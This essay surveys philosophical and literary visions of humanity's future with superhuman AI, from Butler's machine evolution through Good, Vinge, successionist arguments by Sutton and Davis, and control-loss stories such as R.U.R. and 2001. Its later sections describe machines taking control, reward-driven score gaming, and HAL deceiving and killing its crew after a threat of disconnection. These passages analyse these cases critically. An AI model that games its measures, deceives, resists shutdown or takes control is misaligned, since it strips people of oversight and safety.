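# Long-run futures of humanity with advanced AI: the philosophical and literary visions

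## What these visions are about, and the terms they share

Since the nineteenth century, novelists, scientists and philosophers have written about what would become of humanity if machines matched or exceeded human intelligence. A long-run vision is a claim about what would then happen to humanity over generations, whether made in a novel, an essay or a formal philosophical argument. This definition excludes short-term forecasts, such as next year's job losses, and stories in which an intelligent robot has no effect on humanity as a whole.

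Intelligent machines appeared in literature long before these visions did. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* recounts how Homer had the god Hephaestus make golden women to serve him at his forge, and how Apollonius of Rhodes imagined Talos, a bronze giant guarding Crete. Neither poet asked what such machines might mean for humanity as a whole.

### From Butler to the present

That question dates to 1863, when the English novelist Samuel Butler described machines as humanity's coming successors. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the discussion site LessWrong, traces the worry from Butler to 1993 and concludes that it grew by small additions from writer to writer, with no single founder. E. M. Forster published *The Machine Stops* in 1909. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, the source of the word "robot", followed in 1920, and Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*,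 about machines that smother people with care, in 1947.

The mathematician John von Neumann then lectured in 1949 on automata that build automata more complex than themselves. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that even if people kept thinking machines subservient, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", a passage that *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) places at the start of the modern debate. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, gave that debate its central argument, that a clever enough machine would build a cleverer one. Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which thinking machines are banned, came out the same year, and D. F. Jones's *Colossus*, in which a defence computer takes over the planet, followed in 1966. Iain M. Banks began his novels about the Culture, a civilisation in the care of vast artificial minds,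 in 1987. The roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the subject its best-known word, singularity, in a 1993 essay. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) brought academic philosophy and economics to the subject.

These visions now have organisations and money behind them. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three current parties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects machines beyond human level to pursue aims at odds with human well-being. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will drive growth and that nobody should restrain it. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) shares neither MIRI's fear of extinction nor Andreessen's enthusiasm.

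Across this century and a half, writers have taken seven main positions. Some expect succession, in which machines take humanity's place, and a few of them welcome it. Others fear a loss of control, in which machines with aims of their own take power against our will. Banks imagined benevolent rule, where greater minds run the world well for the people in it. Moravec and Hanson wrote about merger, in which humans become machines. Forster's story describes slow decline, where nobody revolts but people lose their abilities and their say because machines do everything for them. Writers on abundance suppose that machines have ended scarcity and ask what people would then live for. Refusal is the demand that people not build such machines at all, or not yet. An author can hold more than one of these positions. Butler, for example, foresaw succession and, in the same article, called for the destruction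 of every machine.

### Four hopes and four fears

The hopes and fears behind these positions recur. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and grouped what they found into four pairs, each a hope and a parallel fear. The examples below come from works they cite.

The hope for immortality, meaning a much longer life, is paired with the fear of inhumanity, meaning the loss of one's identity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expressed the hope in the subtitle of a book he co-wrote, *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. The fear appears in "White Christmas", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a firm copies a woman's mind into a household device. The copy believes she is the original woman, but she has to make the woman's toast.

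Ease, a life free of work, is paired with obsolescence, in which people are no longer needed. Citizens of Banks's Culture never need to hold a job, while in *R.U.R.* the robots do all the work and people become superfluous.

Gratification is the hope that machines will fulfil our desires, and it is paired with alienation, the fear that humans will become redundant to each other. In the film *Her*, a lonely man finds love with an operating system. In Isaac Asimov's *The Naked Sun*, settlers have so many robots attending them that they can hardly bear to share a room with another person.

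Dominance, or power over others, is paired with uprising. Talos protects Crete from its enemies, whereas in *The Terminator* a military computer network turns on the people who built it. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (2024) restates the scheme and gives each pair a field of use, which for dominance and uprising is the armed forces.

Cave and Dihal hold that control mediates between the hope and the fear in every pair. Both involve much the same machine with much the same powers, but in the fear people no longer direct it. Introducing a Cambridge lecture on the subject, Dihal suggests that the two are so hard to separate because a machine would need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and those same qualities would give it the autonomy to choose not to.

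This seems right for soldiers and companions but less so for dishwashers, which make life much easier with no autonomy. "Control" is also ambiguous. It can refer to whether machines do as people tell them, or to whether people still run their own affairs when machines obey. Asimov's settlers have perfectly obedient robots and are still alienated, and the humans of *R.U.R.* are superfluous before any robot rebels. In both cases, people have stopped directing their own lives without any machine disobeying them. This distinction separates loss of control from slow decline.

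The scheme is a useful map of what people have imagined, but the works that Cave and Dihal cite are overwhelmingly European and American, and a count of stories doesn't show how likely any of them is. The public also doesn't give the four pairs equal weight. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected fears and hopes from 330 people, a sample representative of the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political views. Reduced employment was the most common fear, with 144 mentions. AI becoming uncontrollable came fourth with 49, behind irresponsible use and misinformation, and reduced social connectedness had 11. The most common hope was better social services, such as medicine, with 74 mentions, and immortality was not among the themes.

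### Good's argument

Good's argument of 1965 is short enough to set out in full. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in all intellectual activities, and went on roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. People designed the ultraintelligent machine.
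4. So it could design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same in its turn.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The third step, which Good leaves unstated but his argument needs, is that the machine is our own best design. If a machine designs better than we do, it can then design one better than itself.

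Good concludes that the machine is the last invention we need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote the sentence without that condition. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* stops just before it, which is odd because MIRI works on the problem of controlling such machines. In the fuller text reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, Good adds that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

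Good's condition is strange because it assumes much of what it is supposed to secure. He proposes that the machine tell people how to control it, rather than that they work this out themselves, but they could rely on its advice only if it were already docile. Good was nevertheless an optimist in 1965. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he expected one within the twentieth century.

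A machine also might not do everything it could. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That may remove the machine's reluctance, but it would not make the machine docile.

Later writers mostly say superintelligence where Good said ultraintelligence. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. What Good wanted from his docile machine is now called alignment, the match between what an AI system aims at and what its makers, or humanity, want. Misalignment is the absence of that match. In a 1959 paper quoted by lukeprog,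 Good had already written that the explosion might end in Utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

### Vinge's singularity

Vinge (1993) adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but drew a harsher conclusion from it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, he claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He objected that a machine of the sort Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

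Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the later future unforeseeable to humans. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled that von Neumann was already using the word in the 1950s, for an approaching point in history beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, only faster. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of riches.

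Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge grouped the work on networks and on human–computer links as intelligence amplification. He thought it was probably an easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in producing human intelligence. His proposals were modest, and some now look familiar. They included chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer, network access that does not tie the user to a desk, and the Internet as a joint human and machine tool.

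Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, since people would take part in the change rather than just watch it, but he admits that he could not show this. Humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified one. One of his informal reviewers also pointed out that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite.

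He believed that novelists had felt the singularity first. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out what technology will do, and more and more of them had run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now put it in the near future. Even a story about an interplanetary civilisation, let alone a galactic empire, seemed to need characters beyond human understanding, whose thoughts no human author could write.

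Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which thinks like a human but much faster, from one that differs in kind. He suggested that if a dog's mind ran at enormous speed, a thousand years of doggy living might never add up to one human insight. A novelist could still write a fast human mind as a character, but not a mind of the stronger kind.

Yet Vinge himself describes what might lie beyond the wall, including minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves, and that grow or shrink to fit the problem in hand. He can do so because it is possible to foresee some of what a mind will do without following its reasoning. A dog knows nothing of employment contracts but still knows when its owner comes home. Read strictly, Vinge's thesis would rule out every vision of life after superintelligence, including his own. A weaker reading allows such visions, because it holds that the details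 become guesswork but some broad features remain open to argument. His own descriptions probably commit him to this weaker reading.

### Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Good and Vinge both assume that an intelligence explosion follows if each machine can design a better one, but neither establishes this, and it can fail if the gains shrink. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10 points better on some scale of intelligence, the successor adds 5 points, the one after that adds 2.5, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the one before, the total stays below *g*/(1 − *r*) whenever *r* is less than 1. Vinge adds that each round would take less time than the last, but when gains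 shrink this way, faster rounds only make the total approach its limit sooner. If the gains instead stay at 10 points and the rounds take a year, then six months, then three, and so on, the total passes any given figure in less than two years.

The outcome therefore depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asks what returns a mind gets, in added intelligence, from reinvesting the intelligence it has, and he leaves the question open. The test case in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is UberTool, an imaginary firm whose tools improve one another. Real firms routinely use their own tools to make better tools, and none has yet pulled far ahead of the rest of the economy, which is some evidence that such loops usually meet diminishing returns. It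 is weaker evidence about a loop with no humans to slow it down.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues, according to the online summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, that researchers will probably reach human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, though copying a human brain may not be. This makes the first steps beyond human level fairly likely, but it doesn't show how large the later steps would be.

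Vinge and Good each described how the process might stall. In Vinge's version, designing better hardware becomes too complex to automate, performance levels off, and people are left with very powerful computers in which nothing ever wakes up. In 1962, Good allowed for a "ceiling" on machine intelligence, though he thought it unlikely. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as firms and countries can when they grow too large.

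A ceiling on intelligence would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2012) points out that an explosion does not require endless improvement, only enough for a program to vastly outperform humans. The important question is how far above human intelligence the ceiling is, and Good had at least the beginnings of an argument about this. He suggested that human neurons may already be about as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and the head about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy. If that is why people are no cleverer than they are, the limit comes from human anatomy and would not apply to a machine.

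## Machines as humanity's successors

If anatomy limits human intelligence but not machine intelligence, people may not remain the most capable beings on Earth. Machines might then replace them, much as some kinds of animals have replaced others. This argument for expecting succession is mostly Butler's. A person can expect succession and still dread it. Successionism is the further view that succession would be acceptable or good.

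### Butler's argument

Butler read *On the Origin of Species* soon after he emigrated to New Zealand in 1859. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". He developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits an unknown country and translates a treatise against machinery, beginning in the chapter *The Book of the Machines*. Taken together, the letter and the treatise give roughly this argument:

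1. Machines develop far faster than animals and plants.
2. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so human use does for machines what natural selection does for organisms.
3. Machines reproduce, though they need people's help to do it.
4. Machines may become conscious by degrees, as living things did.
5. Human abilities will not grow at a comparable rate.
6. So machines will in time surpass people and hold the real power over the world.

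To show how fast machines have developed, Butler compares the simple lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of his day. The treatise in *Erewhon* supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and compares this with what machines have achieved in the last thousand. Its writer fears the rate of change, not any existing machine. He considers whether people might keep up, with small children learning differential calculus from their nurses, but thinks it unlikely. Butler could already point in *Erewhon* to engines that did sums faster and more accurately than people.

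The second step matters because it requires only that each buyer prefer the more useful engine, and nobody has to want machines to rule. In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a survey of early writing on evolving machines, Taylor and Dorin (2018) point out that by 1872 Butler saw economic interest as the force behind the process and had come to think of machines as something like parasites on their makers.

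Reproduction looks like the weakest part of the analogy. In the letter to *The Press*, Butler jokes about courtship between steam engines and concedes that machines depend on people for the survival of their kind. He takes some comfort from this, since machines that need us would have reason to treat us well, as we treat horses and dogs. In *Erewhon* he gives a better answer by pointing out that some flowers cannot reproduce without bees, yet nobody denies that they reproduce. Machines likewise reproduce through people, and other machines already do much of the work. But people, unlike bees, could in principle decide to stop, so the argument also depends on the assumption that they won't.

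Butler gives consciousness the most attention. His Erewhonian writer argues that a visitor who saw the Earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have thought it could never produce conscious beings. The writer then describes a plant that closes on a fly but ignores a raindrop, and a potato in a dark cellar that sends its shoots towards the window. If this behaviour involves a little consciousness, then the more advanced machines may have a little too. If it involves none, then conscious beings descended from things without consciousness, and machines might have conscious descendants in the same way. In either case, we can't infer from today's machines lacking consciousness that later ones will lack it too. The argument is a good one, but it establishes only a possibility. Plants and animals might share something that machines lack, and Butler has no independent test for consciousness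 with which to check.

Machines could succeed humanity without being conscious, because they might still outcompete people. Consciousness matters more to whether anyone should welcome the succession than to whether it happens.

Butler gave reasons both to welcome machine successors and to fear them. In an 1863 letter, he describes them as our moral superiors, free of jealousy, greed and guilt, and says people will live better as their domestic animals than they did in the wild. But he ends the letter by calling for all machines to be destroyed, and the Erewhonian writer doubts that it will ever be safe to trust a machine's moral sense. Some reviewers thought the Erewhon chapters were a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied this, though he never said exactly how seriously he meant them.

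### Machines as extra limbs

Butler also wrote the main objection to his own argument. He recalls in a preface to *Erewhon* that he published a second newspaper article, treating machines from a different point of view, and based a later passage of the novel on it. In that passage, another Erewhonian writer defends machines as extensions of the human body. He describes an umbrella as an organ that people put on when it rains. A rich man, with transport and servants at his call, has a larger body in this sense than a poor man, and the poor, he says, respect the rich as a higher form of life.

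If machines are limbs, they can't succeed us any more than our hands can. Instead, a single creature evolves that is part flesh and part equipment. This view raises a different fear, that machines will make differences in physique matter so little that the human body decays through disuse.

Both sides can appeal to the same facts. *The Machines*, the chapter that continues the hostile treatise, calls the eye a machine for the creature in the brain to look through, and says that an astronomer is helpless without the telescope he has made part of himself. A defender of machines takes this to show how far our bodies extend, while the hostile writer takes it to show how dependent we have become.

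One way to choose between the two views is to ask what would happen to the machines if people disappeared. An umbrella would do nothing, and every other machine Butler knew would soon have stopped for lack of fuel and repair, so by this test they were all limbs. A system of machines that could find its own energy, repair itself and build replacements would not be a limb, even if it began as one. The two Erewhonian writers may therefore both be right, about different stages of the same development.

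### How common the idea was before computers

Taylor and Dorin found the idea in novels, magazine stories and scientific essays from long before anyone had built an electronic computer. In 1844 Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, wrote with awe of machines making machines. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge debating club a mechanical brain of wheels and bands that could learn from experience. He added that such a machine might make others like itself, with accidental variations, and that the ones best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest. Marshall went further than Butler, because his machines would undergo natural selection in the ordinary sense, without humans using them.

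George Eliot wrote about machines succeeding humanity in an 1879 essay whose narrator remarks that such ideas seem to be floating in the air like germs. The theme reached American pulp magazines in the twentieth century. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929), machines learn to design their own offspring and humanity dies out. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, Wright thought only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented this. In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), killer robots build and redesign themselves after their human makers can no longer safely go near them. Wright, Campbell and Dick all used self-design to speed up machine evolution, and Wright and Campbell did so decades before Good's paper.

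John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) is the clearest early story to offer machine successors as a consolation for human extinction. Humans and machines live in peace until invaders from another solar system attack. The machines design a superior machine to repel them, which leads to still better ones, and the last of these defeats the invaders but is the only survivor. Before they die, the last two humans tell each other that evolution will continue in a "better flesh" that knows neither sickness nor decay. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal was also hopeful, but he expected people to become partly mechanical. In his 1929 book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, he called the normal human being an evolutionary dead end.

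According to Taylor and Dorin, most of these writers thought the evolution of ever more intelligent machines was inevitable, and only Čapek gave serious attention to people controlling how robots reproduce. Nearly all of those who imagined a happy partnership described something worse elsewhere in their work. The writers' agreement shouldn't count as evidence that the forecast is true, because they were extending the same trend, many of them under Darwin's influence and some under Butler's, and Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English. The survey does show that the idea doesn't depend on anything peculiar to computers.

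### From warning to welcome

In *Mind Children*, Moravec gave the friendlier version its main image by describing intelligent machines as the offspring of human minds. He argued that culture already passes on much of what genes once had to carry. Machines able to maintain and improve themselves would complete the change, because culture would no longer need human bodies. He expected these machines to depend on us at first, as children do, and then to outgrow us, though he also proposed that people could join them by gradually replacing their brains with machinery.

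Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, borrowed the image of robots as our children. In his 1994 article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* he answered yes, and included among those robots people who had rebuilt their own ageing bodies and brains. Calling robots our children presents their succession as an inheritance rather than the takeover Butler described.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through reward), has made the case for succession in talks since 2023. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession is inevitable and encourages people to think of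 it positively.

The public knows about the best-known dispute over successionism largely through Elon Musk, who took part in it. *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* (Indian Express, 2026) quotes his testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk said he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that remark. The Hong Kong newspaper am730 reports that Page made the accusation at a birthday party in 2015.

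Musk had a stake in this story because he was suing over what he said was OpenAI's founding purpose. The jury rejected his claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't settle what Page said. The physicist Max Tegmark had already described an argument between the two men, including the charge of speciesism, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, so the quarrel itself is fairly credible. Musk's summary of Page's position deserves more caution, because he was Page's opponent in the argument and was recalling it eleven years later.

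Musk's own position is less clear. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humanity was not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was unfortunately increasingly probable. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In April 2025 he repeated the comparison without expressing hope or regret. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who quotes both posts in Arena's *The Silicon Man*, thinks that he had given up, but in the later post he only makes a prediction, without judging whether the outcome would be good or bad. In an undated remark on the website organism.earth, he calls people the bootloader for AI and soon afterwards describes merging with AI as the best case. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological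 bootloader", which sounds like approval, although she gives the line without its context.

### Davis's case for a human purpose

Davis gives the fullest recent argument for welcoming succession. She argues that carbon life has to come first, because carbon compounds form and break easily enough for life to start by itself, whereas nothing in nature assembles a computer chip. But digital minds would have a great advantage once they existed, because they could experiment on themselves in ways that nobody can experiment on a human brain. Such a mind could copy itself, try a different change on each copy, keep the changes that worked, and hold the original in reserve. In her view, carbon life therefore has every reason to build its digital successor.

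She infers from this that humanity's purpose may be to build superintelligence, or in her words, that "man evolved to mine the silicon". She compares this to the purpose of a finch's curved beak. Nobody designed the beak, but it is for cracking nuts, because the need to crack nuts explains why it exists and cracking nuts is what it does.

Davis raises an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If we learned that aliens had bred us for food, that would explain our existence and give us a purpose, but hardly anyone would accept it as the meaning of life. She replies that a real meaning must also be cosmic in scale, connected to ordinary lives, and good. Superintelligence could be connected to ordinary lives because developers train AI models on an enormous body of human writing, so it would contain something of almost everyone who has posted online. She admits that the case for the machines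 being good is the most tenuous of the three.

The comparison with the finch has a problem that comes before Nozick's. Finches with suitable beaks ate better and left more young, which is why the beak is *for* cracking nuts. No human ancestor left more children by building a superintelligence. Our ancestors' intelligence helped them with food, tools and each other. If it also lets us build digital minds, that is a later effect and can't explain why the intelligence evolved. Davis speaks of an evolutionary "need" for digital minds, but natural selection doesn't favor traits for their future effects. Her account of carbon and silicon may explain why biological minds would have to come before digital ones, but it doesn't follow that biological minds evolved in order to produce digital ones.

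### Whether evolution makes succession good or inevitable

Even if Butler was right that machines evolve, what they become would not necessarily be better than what they replace. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself in the conditions of the time. Tapeworms, for example, descend from worms that had a gut, and they lost it because a parasite that absorbs its host's food doesn't need one. In Butler's process, machines that serve people spread as long as people do the selecting. But once machines can reproduce without help, as in Marshall's version, the machines best at getting fuel and parts will spread, and nothing in that process preserves the gentleness that Butler imagined in 1863.

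It is also unclear whether there is a single dominant position for machines to inherit. A blog post on Butler's letter, *darwin among the machines*, questions the premise that humans now rule the Earth from the top of the evolutionary tree. Evolution branches, and new forms often live beside old ones, as mammals do beside insects. People would lose their place only if machines competed with them for the same things, such as land and energy. Such competition may well happen, but the claim that it will needs a separate argument.

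The claim of inevitability has a different weakness. In Butler's argument, people select machines as breeders select animals, and they can change what they select for. Butler writes that no truly philosophic mind could doubt the machines' eventual supremacy, then immediately calls on people to prevent it. Sutton tries to fill this gap with his first step. If nobody can speak for humanity, a country or company that stops will be overtaken by one that doesn't. This is a serious argument, but it is about politics and competition, and evolution adds little to it. Its strength depends on whether rivals can make agreements and check that others keep them.

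Believing that succession is inevitable can also help bring it about, since people who think they cannot stop it have little reason to try. Teslo reports meeting a developer at a large AI laboratory who found the idea of permanent rule by an AI unwelcome, but was certain that superintelligence would arrive and saw no alternative once it did. She objects that people still have some authority over the technology and ought to decide what they want from it. Her evidence is a few weeks of conversations in San Francisco, and she says successionism doesn't seem common even there.

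Successionists can reach the same conclusion without appealing to evolution, by arguing that thought, happiness and understanding are what matter, whatever body they occur in. If machines could have more of all three, preferring humans merely because they are human looks like a prejudice. Davis argues that we are not the kindest, cleverest or happiest creatures possible, so anyone who values humanity for such qualities must admit that something better could exist. Successionists can also compare machines to children, since parents do not usually feel robbed when their children surpass them.

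This argument is much better than the one from evolution, but it supports succession only by machines that have the valued qualities, and it doesn't show that the machines companies build would have them. If Musk reports Page correctly, Page asked only that AI survive, which a mindless but durable system could do.

The charge of speciesism also doesn't answer the question Musk says he asked, which was about AI wiping out all humans. One can object to that without giving humans any special rank, because killing billions of people who want to live would be just as wrong if the victims were conscious machines. Comparing AI to children who surpass their parents doesn't fit this case either, since such children don't ordinarily kill their parents. The charge of speciesism is stronger if nobody is killed, for example if people freely chose over several centuries to have only machine descendants.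 Someone who still objected would have to say what had been lost, and the answer would depend on what those descendants were like.

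## Machines that escape human control

Successionists imagine people making way for machines willingly, or at least without regret, but other writers expect machines to take over against our will. Turing (1951) stated this expectation early and plainly in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, and said they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

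Turing's mother recalled that he was particularly fond of Butler's book in his late teens, and he listed *The Book of the Machines* among the references of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Historians disagree about how far he was joking in his 1951 talk. He also used the talk to tease intellectuals who feared for their jobs, saying that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

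Even if he was serious, his argument has a gap, because a machine could be much cleverer than we are and still have no reason to take control. Writers have supplied three reasons. Machines might rebel because people exploit them, they might do terrible damage by carrying out an order too literally, or they might seek control because it helps with whatever else they want. Popular retellings treat these as the same, although a precaution against one may do nothing about the others. Treating a machine kindly, for example, won't help if its orders are badly worded.

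### The revolt of exploited workers

Exploited robot workers revolt in Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which appeared in Czech in 1920 and in English in 1923. The robots are living creatures grown from an artificial substance. Their designer, the engineer young Rossum, reasons that the best worker is the cheapest, the one with the fewest needs, so he leaves out everything that doesn't help with work, such as feeling happy or wanting to play the piano. The company sells robots by the thousand. When American workmen riot and smash them, people give the robots guns to fight back, and governments then turn them into soldiers.

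Helena Glory comes to the factory on behalf of the Humanitarian League, which wants a better life for robots, and marries the general manager. She persuades Dr Gall, the head of research, to make some robots more human, hoping they will understand people and not hate them. Gall changes a few hundred, mainly in what he calls their "irritability". One of these is Radius, who is in charge of the library. He refuses to work, complains that people only give orders, and says he wants to be master over people. Radius flinches violently when Gall pricks his hand, and his heart flutters like a human heart when Gall threatens him with destruction. Soon afterwards an international robot organisation orders all robots to kill mankind, save the factories and return to work.

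While they wait for the attack, the humans argue about who caused it. The builder Alquist blames everyone who put profit and progress first. Gall blames his own changes, because they made robots aware of their superiority. Busman, who keeps the accounts, objects that only about one robot in a million has Gall's changes. He blames the number of robots, and adds that customers, not managers, decided how many the company made. Čapek doesn't choose between these explanations, and they are compatible. Gall's robots could have led the revolt and supplied its grievance, the millions of ordinary robots could have given it strength, and Europe's governments could have provided the military training.

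This kind of revolt requires machines that care how people treat them. Young Rossum's original robots apparently don't, so Helena's humane reform helps create the danger she hoped to prevent. One precaution would be never to build machines that can suffer or resent anything, and another would be to treat such machines well from the start. Starting later may not be enough, since Radius turns down Helena's offer to put him in charge of other robots.

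The robots win, but they cannot reproduce, and Helena has burned the only copy of the formula for making more. In the epilogue, set a year later, they have dug a billion tons of coal for generations that will never exist. Eight million robots have died, and within twenty years none will be left. They have spared one human, Alquist, because he works with his hands, but he is not a scientist and cannot recover the formula. Then he comes across two robots, Primus and a second Helena, who laugh together and protect each other. He tests them by threatening to dissect one, and each offers to die in the other's place. He lets them go, calling them Adam and Eve.

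The play ends with the last human blessing the robot couple who will succeed humanity. The couple are among the robots that Gall made more human, so the change that caused Radius's hatred probably caused their love too. A maker who wanted machines capable of love might therefore have to risk their hatred.

### Orders carried out too exactly

Machines without feelings can still do things nobody wanted. Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued this in the *Science* paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He attacked the common belief that a machine must remain subject to its makers because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in. His evidence was a draughts program that reviewed its past games and changed the weight it gave to different features of a position. After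 ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

Norbert Wiener compared machines that escape human control to magic in stories. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. His son then dies in an accident at work, and the employer sends £200 as compensation. In both stories the magic fulfills the request as worded, without the conditions the person took for granted.

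Wiener adds the tale of the fisherman who frees a genie from a bottle and finds that it has vowed to kill him. This example doesn't fit, because the genie isn't misreading an instruction. It is a prisoner that turns on the first person it meets, which makes it much closer to Radius than to the broom. People have evidently been confusing resentment with literal obedience for a long time.

Wiener argues that a machine is dangerous only if people give it a purpose that leaves out something they care about and then cannot intervene in time. If the machine is slow, its owner can correct a badly chosen purpose before it does much harm. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes 10,000 unsaleable bottles a day and he takes 180 days to notice, he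 is left with 1.8 million. A factory that was no more intelligent but ran a hundred times as fast would leave him with 180 million in the same time.

Wiener thought an off switch would not be enough, because the owner also has to know when to use it. A machine that learns may reach its conclusions by stages that nobody has followed, and people might not work out what it was doing until it had finished. His worst case was a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He concluded that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

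A machine can understand what people intend without being guided by it. This weakens the objection that a really intelligent machine would know what we meant. The objection answers the folk tales fairly well. The broom is dangerous because it is stupid, and a good human assistant given the same order would stop when the tub was full. Today's language models also usually grasp what a loosely worded request is for. But a student who knows that an exam is meant to test understanding may still memorise the answers. Similarly, if developers reward a system for its score on some measure, it can learn to raise the score in ways they would reject, however well it understands why they chose the measure.

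Wiener also saw a conflict between intelligence and obedience. Slave owners wanted slaves who were both clever and subservient, and he thought nobody could fully have both. A clever Greek slave must often have controlled his less intelligent Roman master. Wiener thought Butler's catastrophe came nearer as machines became more capable, but he offered the slave only as an analogy and never explained what a machine would want.

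### HAL and the conflicting orders

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is harder to classify. HAL reports a fault that the astronauts can't find, and they discuss disconnecting it. It then kills all but one of them, for reasons the film never fully explains.

Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* explains why the ship's computer, HAL, breaks down. According to LitCharts' study guide *2001*, mission planners have ordered HAL to hide the voyage's real purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. The conflict between truth and concealment leads HAL to make errors, though it might have coped if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. The 1984 sequel film also blames the orders. An online essay on the original film quotes HAL's creator in the sequel as saying, "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie."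 Stanley Kubrick, who directed the original film, gave a different reason in a 1969 interview. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* quotes him as saying that HAL had an emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible.

On Clarke's account, HAL's case resembles that of Wiener's broom, except that the apprentice's order left something out and HAL's two orders can conflict. HAL can be truthful and keep the secret as long as nobody asks about it, but once the crew grow curious it can't do both. Killing the crew would remove the conflict, because nobody would be left to deceive. Nobody intended that solution, but the orders don't rule it out.

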